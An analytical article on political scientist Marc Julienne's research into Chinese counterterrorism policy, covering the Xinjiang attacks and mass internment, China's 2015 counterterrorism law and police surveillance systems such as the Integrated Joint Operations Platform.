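# Marc Julienne on counterterrorism, surveillance and the security state in China

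## Julienne's research and the background in Xinjiang

Marc Julienne is a French political scientist who works on China's foreign and security policy. He directs the Center for Asian Studies at Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations, in Paris. In his research on China's internal security, he argues that the way Beijing fights terrorism, above all in the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region in the north-west, shows that China has become a security state (*État sécuritaire*), which puts control and the prevention of threats to its own rule before everything else. He sees it moving towards a new form of totalitarianism under Xi Jinping, who has led the Communist Party since 2012.

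Julienne came to the subject through think tanks. He was a researcher at Asia Centre in Paris in 2013 and 2014, when attacks that Beijing blamed on Uyghur militants spread from Xinjiang to other Chinese cities. In 2015 he was a visiting fellow at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, where he met the two co-authors of his English-language articles on terrorism. From 2015 to 2019 he worked at the Foundation for Strategic Research, a French defence and security institute. He was also a visiting scholar at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences in 2017, which suited his doctoral project, part of which was to trace how Chinese academics think about terrorism. He joined Ifri in 2020 as head of China research.

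### The thesis and the shorter texts

Julienne defended his doctoral thesis on 27 May 2021 at Inalco, the French national institute for oriental languages and civilisations, under the supervision of Jean-François Huchet. Its title translates as "Chinese counter-terrorism strategies: reflecting the rise of the security state". According to the summary in Inalco's *Marc Julienne, winner of the Irondelle 2021 thesis prize* (2022), he studied China's strategies at home and abroad to understand the nature of its political regime. He starts with Chinese scholarship and law on terrorism and with the political language of securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. He then follows what the authorities did in Xinjiang from the 1990s onwards, and ends with policy abroad, including the pressure on Uyghurs living outside China.

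The French defence ministry's directorate for international relations and strategy funded part of this research, paying for Julienne's doctorate from 2016 to 2019. Over the same years he was an associate at IRSEM, a strategic research institute attached to the French military academy. The ministry has its own interest in Chinese security policy, so it was not a neutral funder, but nothing in the record suggests that it steered his conclusions, which concern the Chinese regime far more than any threat to France. In 2022 the French association for the study of war and strategy gave the thesis its Bastien Irondelle prize, awarded annually for work in those fields and on defence. The prize shows that specialists in strategic studies thought highly of the thesis, but it does not settle whether "neo-totalitarian" is the right word for China, which is a question for a different set of scholars.

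Besides the thesis, readers can judge Julienne's work by a handful of short pieces. Julienne, Wu and colleagues (2014) covered topics from the war in Iraq to food safety in *China Analysis*, an Asia Centre bulletin on Chinese-language debates, but Julienne alone wrote the article on terrorism in China. Its footnotes cite two of his earlier pieces in the same bulletin, one on stability in Xinjiang (August 2013) and one on the new National Security Commission (February 2014). He was already writing about both the region and the security institutions before his doctoral funding began.

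In 2015, Julienne wrote a four-part series for The Diplomat, an online magazine on the Asia-Pacific, with Moritz Rudolf and Johannes Buckow of MERICS. *The Terrorist Threat in China* (2015) opened the series, *Beyond Doubt* (2015) covered the attacks, and *How the Chinese Government Fights Terrorism* (2015) covered Beijing's reaction. The fourth part dealt with the international side. Because all three men signed the series, no sentence in it can safely be attributed to Julienne alone.

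The last text, *Centenaire du PCC* (Julienne 2021), is a four-page survey of Xi's rule that a French magazine published for the Party's hundredth anniversary, within weeks of the thesis defence. In it, Julienne describes a "triple lock" (*triple verrouillage*) on Xinjiang, which the state closes off physically, digitally and culturally. He also notes that China sanctioned MERICS, his former host, in March 2021 in response to European sanctions on four Xinjiang security officials.

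Julienne's research contains surprisingly little about surveillance technology. The 2015 series has a few sentences on cameras and data, and the centenary article has a single clause. Readers who want to know how the systems work need to consult other researchers.

Julienne has also turned to other subjects. Ifri lists twenty publications under his name between April 2023 and April 2026, on Taiwan, French and European policy towards China, the Chinese lunar programme, satellite internet and quantum technology. None has Xinjiang or policing as its stated subject. Ifri's entries for about 2020 to 2022 are similar, with several on Covid-19 and on China's image in Europe. His biography still lists China's "security apparatus" as a research area, but he published his argument about Xinjiang in 2021 or earlier, before some of the most important evidence came out.

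### Xinjiang before the camps

The Uyghurs, a Turkic-speaking and mostly Muslim people, are the largest non-Han group in Xinjiang (the Han are China's ethnic majority). Kazakhs, Kyrgyz, Tajiks, Mongols and Hui, who are Chinese-speaking Muslims, also live there. The region's name is disputed. IRIS (2019), a French think tank, points out that the choice of name signals a political position, and supporters of independence call the region East Turkestan.

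Accounts of when Xinjiang became Chinese differ by a century. Julienne, Rudolf and Buckow put the annexation in the 18th century, while a witness told Canada's parliament, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, that the region joined the Chinese sphere only in the 19th. Each account has some basis, since the Qing dynasty conquered the territory in the 1750s and made it a province in 1884. An organised independence movement dates from the 1920s. The movement was never united, and IRIS notes that its divisions have more than once benefited Beijing.

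The modern conflict took shape around 1989. According to The Diplomat series, Uyghur culture and religion had been reviving for a decade when the Tiananmen protests and student protests in Xinjiang convinced the leadership that it needed tighter control. Meanwhile, the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan gave hope to separatists and encouraged radical Islamism in the region. The series draws a firm distinction between the general Uyghur population, including those who campaign for more autonomy, and the few who would take part in terrorism. Much of the later argument about China's policy is about whether the state kept that distinction.

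Potter (2013), writing in an American military journal, lists other, more ordinary sources of Uyghur resentment: the growing insistence on Mandarin in schools, limits on religious leaders and practices, widening economic inequality and heavy migration into the region. He adds that nobody can measure this dissatisfaction conclusively, though it seemed to have grown over two decades.

On 5 July 2009 Uyghurs in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, protested over the killing of Uyghur workers at a factory in southern China. The protest turned into China's deadliest ethnic rioting in decades. The government counted 197 dead, most of them Han, but Uyghur organisations disputed its account. Within days Beijing blamed Rebiya Kadeer, a Uyghur businesswoman and activist in exile, according to a state news agency report cited by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. SIPRI reviewed the region's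 violence some years later and found no way to substantiate links between rebellion inside China, foreign involvement and global terrorist groups.

The nature of the violence changed four years after the riots. The table lists the main attacks of 2013 and 2014, with figures from Julienne's 2014 article and the 2015 series.

| Date | Place | Attack | Dead | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2013 | Tiananmen Square, Beijing | Car driven at the barriers, then fire | 5, three of them in the car | 38 |
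| March 2014 | Kunming railway station | Knives, eight attackers | 8, or about 33 | 120, or about 145 |
| 30 April 2014 | Urumqi railway station | Bomb and knives | 3 | 79 |
| 22 May 2014 | Urumqi open-air market | Vehicles and explosives | 31 | 79 or 94 |
| September 2014 | Luntai, Xinjiang | Series of explosions | 50, of whom 40 "rioters" | 50 or 54 |

Julienne's 2014 article says that the Kunming attackers stabbed eight people to death. The 2015 series gives only a combined toll of 72 dead and 356 injured for the attacks in Beijing, Kunming and Urumqi. Subtracting the figures for the other three attacks leaves about 33 dead and 145 injured in Kunming. The higher death toll is the credible one, and the eight is probably a slip, since he also gives eight as the number of attackers.

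Luntai presents a more serious difficulty, because no outsider could check who the dead were or how they died. The first reports gave a toll of two. Three days later the official media raised it to 50 and described 40 of the dead as rioters, some of them suicide bombers. Julienne and his co-authors write that across the region officials release very little information, few independent journalists work there, and it is hard to tell terrorism from local revolt or state repression. They still call the attacks in Beijing, Kunming and Urumqi indisputable terrorism. That judgement is well supported, because all three took place in busy public places and most of the victims were civilians.

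More attacks followed, including one on a coal mine in Aksu in 2015. By then Zhang Chunxian, the Party secretary of Xinjiang, had called for a "people's war on terror".

### Mass internment and the United Nations assessment

Chen Quanguo, previously Party secretary of Tibet, replaced Zhang in August 2016 and oversaw a change in both the scale and the method of repression in Xinjiang. Joanne Smith Finley, who teaches Chinese studies at Newcastle University, spent two weeks in Urumqi that September and returned to Urumqi and Kashgar in the summer of 2018. In a written statement for the Canadian House of Commons, she compares the two visits using her own interviews and observations. She begins with disappearances, camps and the detention of famous cultural figures. She describes the detention of these figures with the Chinese saying about killing the chicken to frighten the monkey.

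In 2017 the regional legislature adopted rules on "de-extremification", which the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, reads as formally legalising mass internment. The institute also describes a manual and other documents in which senior security officials ordered the region to watch Uyghurs closely and to build and expand camps faster. "Legalising" is a little strong for the first version of the rules, which referred to transforming people through education. The rules did not expressly provide for the "vocational" centres until an amendment in October 2018, more than a year after the authorities had begun to fill them.

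Beijing at first denied that the camps existed, then acknowledged them as training centres for combating extremism. The authorities held Gulbahar Haitiwaji in one of these centres even though the accusation against her was treason. Her daughter, who lived in France, spoke about her on French television in February 2019. By then, according to Mémoire d'Auschwitz (2021), Haitiwaji had been detained for two years with almost no outside contact.

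Estimates of how many people went through the camps vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

- The witness before Canada's parliament spoke of hundreds of thousands of detainees since 2017.
- Mémoire d'Auschwitz, a Belgian remembrance organisation, gives more than a million and credits the United Nations. The figure became famous in August 2018, when a member of the UN committee on racial discrimination cited credible reports of it. The UN had not made a count of its own.
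- The French journalist Alain Lewkowicz writes that satellite images from 2018 show at least 200 camps with room for up to three million people. That is an estimate of capacity, and it cannot tell anyone how many people were inside.

This evidence supports a range of several hundred thousand to about a million. No independent body has had enough access to narrow the range.

On 31 August 2022, the UN human rights office published its assessment of human rights concerns in Xinjiang. It had studied Chinese laws, official documents and satellite images and interviewed 40 people who had lived in the region, including 26 who had been detained or had worked in detention facilities. The office concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations while applying its policies against terrorism and "extremism". It found a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention, at least between 2017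 and 2019, and credible allegations of torture. It wrote that the detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". The office gave no total for the number of detainees. China rejected the document as disinformation.

The UN office's assessment confirms the core of what Julienne had written a year earlier, when he described internment in Xinjiang as massive and indiscriminate. It also traces the abuses to counter-terrorism policy, which he had studied. Unlike some of the governments he had in mind, the UN office did not use the word genocide. Julienne wrote that many states denounced the treatment of Xinjiang's minorities as grave violations of human rights and as genocide, but he did not call it genocide himself. His account somewhat overstated how many states had adopted the term. By mid-2021 the United States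 government had used it, but in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands the votes to use it had come from parliaments, not governments.

The Chinese government says that everyone in the training centres had "graduated" by the end of 2019. The UN office could not verify this. It found that prison sentences in Xinjiang had increased in number and length, and took this as a sign that detention was shifting from the camps to the ordinary prison system. If so, a camp's closure is weak evidence that its inmates went home.

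Chen left Xinjiang at the end of 2021, but close policing continued. A journalist who spent a week there in autumn 2023 told IRIS (2024) that police followed him on and off in person and, he suspected, all the time online. Uyghurs who had offered to connect with him on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, blocked him soon after they talked. His account covers surveillance, not the prisons. Beijing doesn't publish how many people it still holds from the campaign, and the estimates of about a million describe the years around 2018, so they can't be used as a figure for 2026.

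## Terrorism and the Chinese response to it

Julienne noted in 2014 that international law had no clear definition of terrorism, and neither he nor his co-authors proposed one. In their examples, they used the word for planned attacks by Uyghur militants, both on travellers at a railway station and on police stations and Party offices, which had been the usual targets in Xinjiang. They treated local revolts as distinct from terrorism, though the two were often hard to tell apart.

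They base their case that the threat was real mainly on the attacks in Beijing, Kunming and Urumqi, which killed 72 people in under eight months. They also thought the violence was changing. Until the late 2000s nearly all the attacks took place in Xinjiang, but from 2013 they reached distant cities, including Guangzhou, where there were two attacks at the railway station, according to the series in The Diplomat. The attackers shifted from targeting police and officials to targeting crowds of ordinary people, and increasingly used explosives as well as knives.

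Julienne had already described these changes in a 2014 article, where he attributed the observations to Li Wei, the head of counterterrorism research at CICIR, a state think tank in Beijing. Li's explanation was that the militants now wanted a religious state rather than a separate nation, and that men who expected paradise killed more freely. The 2015 series repeats Li's observations but leaves out his explanation. The omission was prudent, because the beliefs of dead attackers are much harder to establish than the location of a bombing, and a religious motive suited Beijing better than a political grievance.

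Official tolls published later differ a little from those in the series. *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang* (2019), a State Council Information Office white paper, gives 31 dead at Kunming and 39 at the Urumqi market, compared with 31 in the series for the market. It gives ten for Luntai, which is the earlier toll of 50 minus the 40 "rioters", so the official count appears to leave out everyone the authorities called an attacker.

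### Local groups and the "vicious circle"

Beijing blamed most of the violence on the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM). Julienne, Rudolf and Buckow disagreed, writing in The Diplomat that the threat appeared to come from scattered local groups with no common chain of command. ETIM seemed to have given way to the Turkestan Islamic Party, which claimed the Urumqi station attack of April 2014 and some bus attacks in 2008. Nobody claimed the great majority of the other attacks.

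What outsiders know about the attackers mostly supports these claims. Rodríguez-Merino's doctoral thesis, *The Terroristization of Xinjiang* (2019), examines how Beijing came to describe the region's violence as terrorism. It identifies the two men who killed 16 border police in Kashgar in 2008 as a taxi driver and a vegetable peddler. The man who drove the car at Tiananmen brought his wife and elderly mother. In *The Politics of Naming Xinjiang Violence as Terrorism (I)* (SOAS China Institute, 2021), Rodríguez-Merino calls ETIM a "nebulous entity" that nobody had heard of before 9/11, although the United Nations, the United States and Britain put it on their terrorist lists.

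The series also contains some contrary evidence. In February 2015 Indonesian police arrested four Uyghurs whom they suspected of planning the Kunming attack, which would mean that it was not purely local. The suspicion proves little, but so does the absence of claims from organisations, which may have had reasons not to claim an attack. "Scattered groups" remains the better description of the two, but it rests on thin evidence, and the original qualifies it with "appears".

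The three men also described Xinjiang as "caught in a vicious circle". Beijing, obsessed with stability, met social unrest with repression. This alienated many Uyghurs and fed hostility towards the Han. Some of that hostility turned violent, and Beijing responded with harsher repression. The Tiananmen driver fits this pattern well. According to Radio Free Asia reports that Rodríguez-Merino cites, the driver had lost a relative in the Urumqi riots of 2009 and vowed revenge after police tore down the courtyard of his mosque.

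The "vicious circle" is a good account of 2009 to 2014 but a doubtful one of the years before and after. Beijing kept up its crackdown in Xinjiang after 2001, yet the white paper lists no attacks between October 1999 and March 2008. Its list ends in December 2016, just before repression became far harsher. Either grievances take years to produce violence, or enough policing can suppress it for long periods.

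### The "people's war on terror"

China began reorganising counterterrorism before the car attack at Tiananmen. In August 2013 the State Council, China's cabinet, set up a leading group under the minister of public security, Guo Shengkun. Its members came from the Party, the army and the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary internal security force. The group replaced looser coordinating groups, and Xi's National Security Commission followed in January 2014. Li Wei described the intended change as a move from "passive defence" to an "active fight" in which the state would strike first.

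The campaign became public after the attacks in Beijing and Kunming. Zhang Chunxian called for a "people's war on terror" in May 2014, and shortly afterwards Guo announced a "strike hard" campaign. Beijing had already used that slogan against ordinary crime in 1983 and against separatism in Xinjiang from 1996. The "people's war" meant recruiting civilians, Uyghurs included, to inform on suspects and help catch them. On 1 August 2014, more than 30,000 residents of Hotan prefecture joined the police in a hunt for ten men.

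The series in The Diplomat also covers reports of arbitrary detention, the forced return of Uyghurs from other provinces to Xinjiang, and limits on fasting, long beards and headscarves. Beijing's own figures suggest that much of the campaign was about religion. The authorities in Xinjiang claim to have arrested 12,995 terrorists between 2014 and early 2019, and to have punished more than twice as many people, 30,645, for "illegal religious activities".

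The People's Armed Police did much of the armed work. Its units trained for hijackings, bombs, riots and hostage-taking, and some were on permanent standby in Xinjiang and elsewhere. According to Rodríguez-Merino, Xinjiang's public security budget rose from 1.54 billion yuan in 2009 to 6.7 billion in 2015, with the largest increase straight after the 2009 riots. Surveillance also grew. In June 2014 the north-eastern province of Liaoning began requiring identity papers to buy matches or a lighter, but an outcry forced officials to drop the rule.

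Beijing also spent money on what it saw as the economic causes of the violence. It tried to raise Uyghur living standards, create jobs and tie the region to the Chinese heartland, especially after it announced the Silk Road Economic Belt in 2013. Julienne and his co-authors thought that some of this had worked, but noted that critics saw other parts as an attempt to assimilate the Uyghurs. Job programmes also do little for people whose grievance is religious, such as being unable to send their sons to a mosque.

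### The legal definition

Officials began drafting a counterterrorism law in April 2014, the month after the Kunming attack, according to a Chinese government history reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2024). The leading counterterrorism body, headed by the police minister, ran the drafting, so the police had the main role in writing the definition of terrorism that they would enforce.

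Julienne, Rudolf and Buckow called the draft definition very vague and open to abuse. The wording they quoted differs from the first draft and probably comes from the second, of February 2015. NPC Observer's page on the law's passage through the legislature, *Counterterrorism Law of the People’s Republic of China*, has no text for the second draft. The table compares their version with the other two, using translations by Zunyou Zhou, a scholar of criminal law at a Max Planck Institute in Germany.

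| Element | First draft, November 2014 | Version quoted in the 2015 series | Law of December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be terrorism | "Thought, speech, or activity" | "Speech or activity" | "Advocacy or activity" |
| Means | Violence, sabotage or threat | The same | The same |
| Immediate target | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| Aim or effect | Social panic, influence on national policy, ethnic hatred, subversion, splitting the state | Social panic, harm to public security, menace to government or international bodies | Social panic, harm to public safety, violation of personal and property rights, coercion of a state organ or international body |
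| Wider purpose | None | None | "Political, ideological, or other objectives" |

The definition's opening words drew the most criticism. In *How China Defines Terrorism* (The Diplomat, 2015), Zhou asked how a thought could be terrorism and guessed that the drafters had meant spreading terrorist ideas, which another part of the same legal article already covered. The clause on means sets no minimum level of harm, so a scuffle counts as violence, whereas the United Nations' draft convention requires death, serious injury or major damage. The aims are also loosely worded, without the qualifiers in European Union law, which refers to "seriously" intimidating a population or "unduly" compelling a government.

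The series joins its last two effects with "and", as if an act had to produce all of them. The Chinese text of the final law uses "or", so one effect is enough.

An attack on civilians such as the one at Kunming meets every version of the Chinese definition of terrorism, as well as the UN and European ones. A riot at a police station is harder to classify. In July 2011 more than a dozen Uyghurs stormed a station in Hotan, and nearly 20 people died, 14 of them Uyghurs shot by police. Officials described a planned separatist attack. In other accounts, the police had broken up a peaceful protest against a clampdown on black veils, and relatives of those arrested went in to demand their release. If these accounts are right, the riot doesn't fit the first draft of the law well, because the crowd was not trying to change national policy or split the state. It easily fits the law as passed, because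 the crowd used violence to coerce a state organ and the phrase "other objectives" covers their aim. The change that brought the definition closer to international practice therefore also made it easier to call this riot terrorism. The UN draft might cover it too, since it includes serious violence meant to compel a government.

Read literally, all three versions exclude a speech that criticises policy in Xinjiang without making a threat. In practice the state had other ways to act against such speech. In September 2014 a court sentenced the Uyghur economist Ilham Tohti to life in prison for separatism. *China's first counter-terror law and its implications for Tibet*, an analysis by the human rights federation FIDH, recounts how the French journalist Ursula Gauthier had to leave China on 31 December 2015, the day before the law took effect. She was forced out over an article that blamed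 government policy for the violence. Julienne and his co-authors had made much the same argument that year.

The legislature passed the law on 27 December 2015 by 158 votes to none, with one abstention. In The Diplomat's *China's Comprehensive Counter-Terrorism Law* (2016), Zhou welcomed the removal of "thought" and judged the definition "quite close to international consensus", but warned that "advocacy" could still mean thought or speech. The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2015* says instead that the law broadened China's definition. The two assessments differ because they compare the law with different earlier texts. It is narrower than the 2014 draft but wider than a 2011 decision, which covered acts that caused or were meant to cause serious harm, and assistance with those acts.

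For most people in Xinjiang, the definition of terrorism probably mattered less than the rules on "extremism", which the law treats as terrorism's ideological basis. The regional rules of 2017 list 15 signs of it, among them "abnormal" beards, face veils and refusing to watch television. None of these requires violence or a threat. The 2015 law also bars the media from reporting on the response to an attack without official permission, so the evidence, which Julienne had already found thin, was likely to become scarcer.

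### The politics of the label

Rodríguez-Merino objects to the word "terrorism". He compares the region's violence with markers drawn from scholarly definitions, including premeditation, civilian victims, indiscriminate violence and a political aim. The attacks in Beijing and Kunming and at the Urumqi market fit closely, but such clear cases were a small fraction of the violence. The 2008 Kashgar attack fits less well because its victims were police. The 2009 riots and a 2013 clash in Sëriqbuya, which began when community workers tried to remove a woman's veil, hardly fit.

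Rodríguez-Merino then compares the violence with how officials described it. In 1990 Beijing called an armed uprising in Baren, in southern Xinjiang, a "counterrevolutionary rebellion", but its 2019 white paper attributed the same event to terrorists. Days before 9/11, officials described the situation in Xinjiang as "better than ever in history". Soon after 9/11 they were warning of a terrorist threat, and they continued to do so during years without attacks. He argues that the label changed, though the events had not, because after 2001 the world accepted counterterrorism as a reason for using force.

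Trédaniel and Lee (2017), in *Explaining the Chinese Framing of the “Terrorist” Violence in Xinjiang*, reach a similar view through securitization theory. In this theory, a state can securitize an issue only if an audience accepts that the state's survival is at stake, whether or not the danger is real. Here the audience is mainly the Han majority. Trédaniel and Lee note that state media kept quiet about the September 2015 attack on a coal mine until shortly after the Paris attacks that November. They trace the habit of seeing Xinjiang as a security problem to the Qing conquest. This history helps explain why the message found a ready audience, but not why policy changed so sharply after 2014. Kam and Clarke (2021), in *Securitization, Surveillance and ‘De-extremization’ in Xinjiang*, put more weight on recent causes, including new technology and the leadership of Xi and Chen Quanguo.

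The main examples in the 2015 series pass Rodríguez-Merino's test, and none of this refutes the series, but it does limit how far one can generalise from those examples. Three or four clear cases of terrorism don't show what the other incidents were, and there were 34 in 2014 alone.

Beijing begins its defence in the white paper with the victims. It claims that separatists, extremists and terrorists carried out "thousands" of attacks between 1990 and 2016, and describes about thirty. Uyghurs were among the victims. In July 2014, for example, attackers killed Juma Tayier, the 74-year-old Uyghur imam of Kashgar's main mosque, who supported the government. Beijing also argues that it acts under the law, protects normal worship and prefers prevention to punishment. *China's Legal Framework and Measures for Counterterrorism* (2024), a later white paper carried by China Daily, adds that Chinese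 law defines terrorism clearly and sets penalties according to the harm caused.

The list of attacks is the strongest part of this defence, even though it mixes bombings with riots and describes the rioters of 2009 as "thousands of terrorists". The legal part is weaker, because Beijing itself says the training centres take in people whose acts were "not serious enough to constitute a crime". *Making Sense of China’s Counterterrorism White Paper* (2019), a critique in the American security outlet The Cipher Brief, grants that jihadists have won over some people in Xinjiang but finds no data behind the claim that the policy works. The end of the attacks is some evidence for that claim, but it doesn't show that mass detention ended them or that milder measures would have failed.

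### From "genuine threat" to "under cover"

In 2015 Julienne, Rudolf and Buckow wrote that China faced "a genuine terrorism threat". In 2021 Julienne wrote that Beijing had built a total security apparatus in Xinjiang "sous couvert de lutte contre le terrorisme" (under cover of fighting terrorism). The two statements are compatible, because a government can use a real threat as a pretext for things it wanted to do anyway.

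The change of tone is also smaller than it looks. Julienne ended his 2014 article by discussing official guidance that told the courts to separate extremism strictly from normal religious practice. He wondered whether such promises were "vœux pieux" (pious wishes) that masked a repressive and generalised campaign. By 2021 he had concluded that they were, as others had before him. In August 2018 a UN committee expressed alarm at mass detentions "sous prétexte" (on the pretext) of fighting religious extremism, in the words of a French text hosted by the human rights group ISHR (2024).

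Still, "under cover" is a claim about motive, which is harder to prove than excess. The scale of the punishment for religious acts and the detention of people who had committed no crime show that the campaign went far beyond terrorists. A cynical government might have acted this way, but so might a frightened one that had come to see ordinary piety as the first step towards a bombing. Trédaniel and Lee lean towards the second explanation when they write that securitization "blinds the leadership" to the failure of its ethnic policy. In his 2021 article, Julienne doesn't consider that possibility or mention the attacks of 2013 and 2014, so a reader who knew only that text could easily conclude that there had been no threat.

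## Surveillance technology and the other means of control in Xinjiang

In his 2021 article, Julienne describes a triple lock on Xinjiang. The physical lock is a large force of police and paramilitaries, and the digital lock is the large-scale use of new surveillance technology. The cultural lock is the destruction of sites and the suppression of traditional and religious practices. Beijing then added the campaign against extremism, which brought mass internment, birth control and forced labour. By 2021, he writes, these measures had become institutions across the region.

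Julienne doesn't explain what each lock contributes, but the division makes sense. It takes police to stop a woman from leaving her town, but they need a database to find out that her brother lives abroad. Neither would keep a grandfather from teaching prayers at home. Closing shrines and banning customs limits what the next generation learns, and the effect lasts after the police have gone.

In practice, the means of control overlap. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a study of a police app, includes Smith Finley's 2018 photograph of a scanning gate at the entrance to the Aq Mosque in Urumqi. Gates of this type also collect identifying data from people's phones without their knowledge. The gate obstructed worshippers, recorded who they were and gave them a reason to stay at home.

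The cultural lock also overlaps with the campaign against extremism, since the 2017 rules against veils and "abnormal" beards belong to both. The triple lock is therefore more useful as a list of instruments than as a theory of how they fit together. The China Project's *How China controls Xinjiang* supports that list and includes much the same instruments: detention outside the law, heavy policing, control of reproduction, coerced labour and the destruction of Uyghur heritage.

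Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) analysed thousands of pages of leaked police files and identified five main sets of policies, according to the institute's own site, The Strategist. Three of these, internment, forced labour and birth control, are also on Julienne's list. The other two, propaganda and surveillance inside people's homes, do not clearly fit any item on it.

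Since Julienne wrote, Beijing has tightened cultural control through national law. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, describe a statute in force since the summer of 2026 that makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity.

### The camera figures of 2015

Julienne, Rudolf and Buckow described an early form of the digital lock in their 2015 series in The Diplomat. They quoted Xi's call for surveillance nets that would "spread from the earth to the sky". In late 2014 the police minister, Guo Shengkun, announced a surveillance programme based on big data. According to the series, it was aimed specifically at Uyghur activists and terrorist groups. The programme thus put activists and terrorists in the same category, although the series had carefully separated them.

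The three men also put the number of cameras at more than 30 million in China and at least 40,000 in Xinjiang's streets, public places and mosques. China had about 1.37 billion people at the time and Xinjiang about 23 million, so there were roughly 22 cameras per 1,000 people nationally and 1.7 per 1,000 in Xinjiang.

The Xinjiang and national camera counts probably cover different things. If they were comparable, Xinjiang would have had less than a tenth of the national density in the middle of a "people's war on terror", which is hard to believe. It would have needed about 500,000 cameras to reach the average. The Xinjiang figure describes cameras in public places, most of which the authorities had probably installed, while the national figure probably includes private cameras in shops, offices and car parks. The Xinjiang figure is also a minimum, and the two may come from different years.

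Other national counts vary just as much. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Facial recognition in China* gives about 100 million cameras for 2013 and more than 700 million for 2025. In 2017, a People's Daily magazine boasted of 20 million in an article about Skynet, a state programme for cameras in public places. In the ASPI report *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) quote that article alongside a claim that Skynet has 600 million cameras, and note that China publishes no comprehensive statistics. These numbers can't form a single series, because that would mean the number of cameras fell by 80 million between 2013 and 2017.

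The number of cameras is also a poor measure of how closely anyone is watching. Another Chinese magazine article from 2017, quoted in *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage 2024), compared 50,000 cameras to 50,000 sleepless police officers who remember faces. The comparison holds only if software can recognise the faces and connect them to other records.

### How the Integrated Joint Operations Platform works

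Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a data system that combines records and flags people for investigation. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch called it "the system of systems" in BuzzFeed News' *Here's How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*. In March 2016, CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a contract to build such a programme, which was supposed to predict terrorism from unusual behaviour.

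Most of what outsiders know about how the Integrated Joint Operations Platform works comes from the app that officials use to communicate with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and had Cure53, a security firm in Berlin, reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the servers, so they could see what officers had to do but not how the central system reached its results.

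Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones collect some data automatically, as do petrol stations, where drivers must swipe an identity card. Officials type in the rest during home visits, on the street or in the camps. They record a person's height, blood type, car, bank account and relatives. They also record whether the person uses any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks, which people in China use to get around censorship.

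The system then links these records to the person's national identity number. This lets the software compare facts that would mean nothing on their own and flag anything that looks abnormal. The table gives examples from the app.

| What the system flags | Records behind the flag | What the officer must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone using another person's car | Vehicle registration and the identity card swiped at the petrol station | The reason for the mismatch |
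| Unusual electricity use | Meter readings | Whether renovation, farming or new appliances explain it |
| A phone that has gone "off-grid" | The phone's tracking data | Why the system lost track of it |
| A stay abroad that is "too long" | Travel records | The country, the reason and any contacts there |
| A relative's new phone number | Phone accounts and family ties | Why the relative got a new number |

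Each flag reaches an officer's phone as an "investigative mission". The officer questions the flagged person or their relatives, often picks an explanation from a menu, and reports whether the police should investigate further.

Officials decide whether the process ends in detention. According to Human Rights Watch, they work from lists of flagged people under an instruction that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Some are sent to camps or prison, while others can't leave their home district or enter public places. When a checkpoint identifies a wanted person, the app gives officers the option to collect information, hold the person for questioning or make an immediate arrest.

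One family's account shows how an ordinary reaction can lead to detention. A woman told Human Rights Watch that an official had phoned her mother and accused her of lying about how long she had had her number. Frightened, the mother bought a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later, the daughter said, the authorities detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call her.

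The app's code doesn't show how often a flag led to detention, but a leaked police bulletin gives figures for one week in June 2017. The bulletin is part of the China Cables, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. That week, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to the camps and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. One week at the height of the campaign may not be typical, but the figures show that a flag could lead to much more than a police visit.

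Ryan and colleagues write that early versions of the platform misidentified people or wrongly classed them as "high risk", and that the police had orders to follow the platform without question. The Intercept (2021) found similar problems in a leaked police database of millions of text messages and call records. The police had flagged former residents as terrorists after they applied for asylum abroad.

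It is unclear how sophisticated the software is. Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview on Chinese AI, says the platform gives individuals risk scores based on their patterns of behaviour. Human Rights Watch found mostly simple rules of the form "if a, then b", though it could not rule out something more advanced on the central servers. The platform may have changed since 2017, but the evidence for simple rules is much more direct than the evidence for scores.

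The Human Rights Watch study also offers better evidence than Julienne's own article for his claim that counterterrorism served as a cover. It concluded that fighting genuine terrorism did not seem to be a central goal of the platform, because many of the behaviours it flagged had no clear link to terrorism. However, a frightened government might also collect everything it can.

### Facial recognition and newer AI

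Julienne does not mention facial recognition or AI in his 2021 article, where he refers only to "nouvelles technologies de surveillance" (new surveillance technologies). Inalco's summary of his thesis does not mention facial recognition or AI either.

The platform uses facial recognition in three ways. Some of the cameras that feed it can recognise faces. Checkpoints can identify people by face, as well as by identity card or phone. Officers can use the app to check whether a face matches the photo on an identity card. The app's code included a login function from Face++, a Chinese facial recognition company, but the function didn't work and the company denied any connection with the platform.

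A face is one of several identifiers the police can use. Ryan and colleagues write that after the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police in Chinese cities traced and visited even people who had covered their faces. The police most likely used phone data.

Face scans also depend on the guards who enforce them. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) tells the story of Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student from a Muslim minority. Outside her own police precinct, she usually pretended that she had left her identity card at home and acted like a rich Han student with no time for face scans. In the summer of 2019 she forgot to do this at a shopping mall. She put her card on the scanner and looked into the camera, and an alarm went off. Her usual trick could work only if guards let people who seemed to be Han through without a scan.

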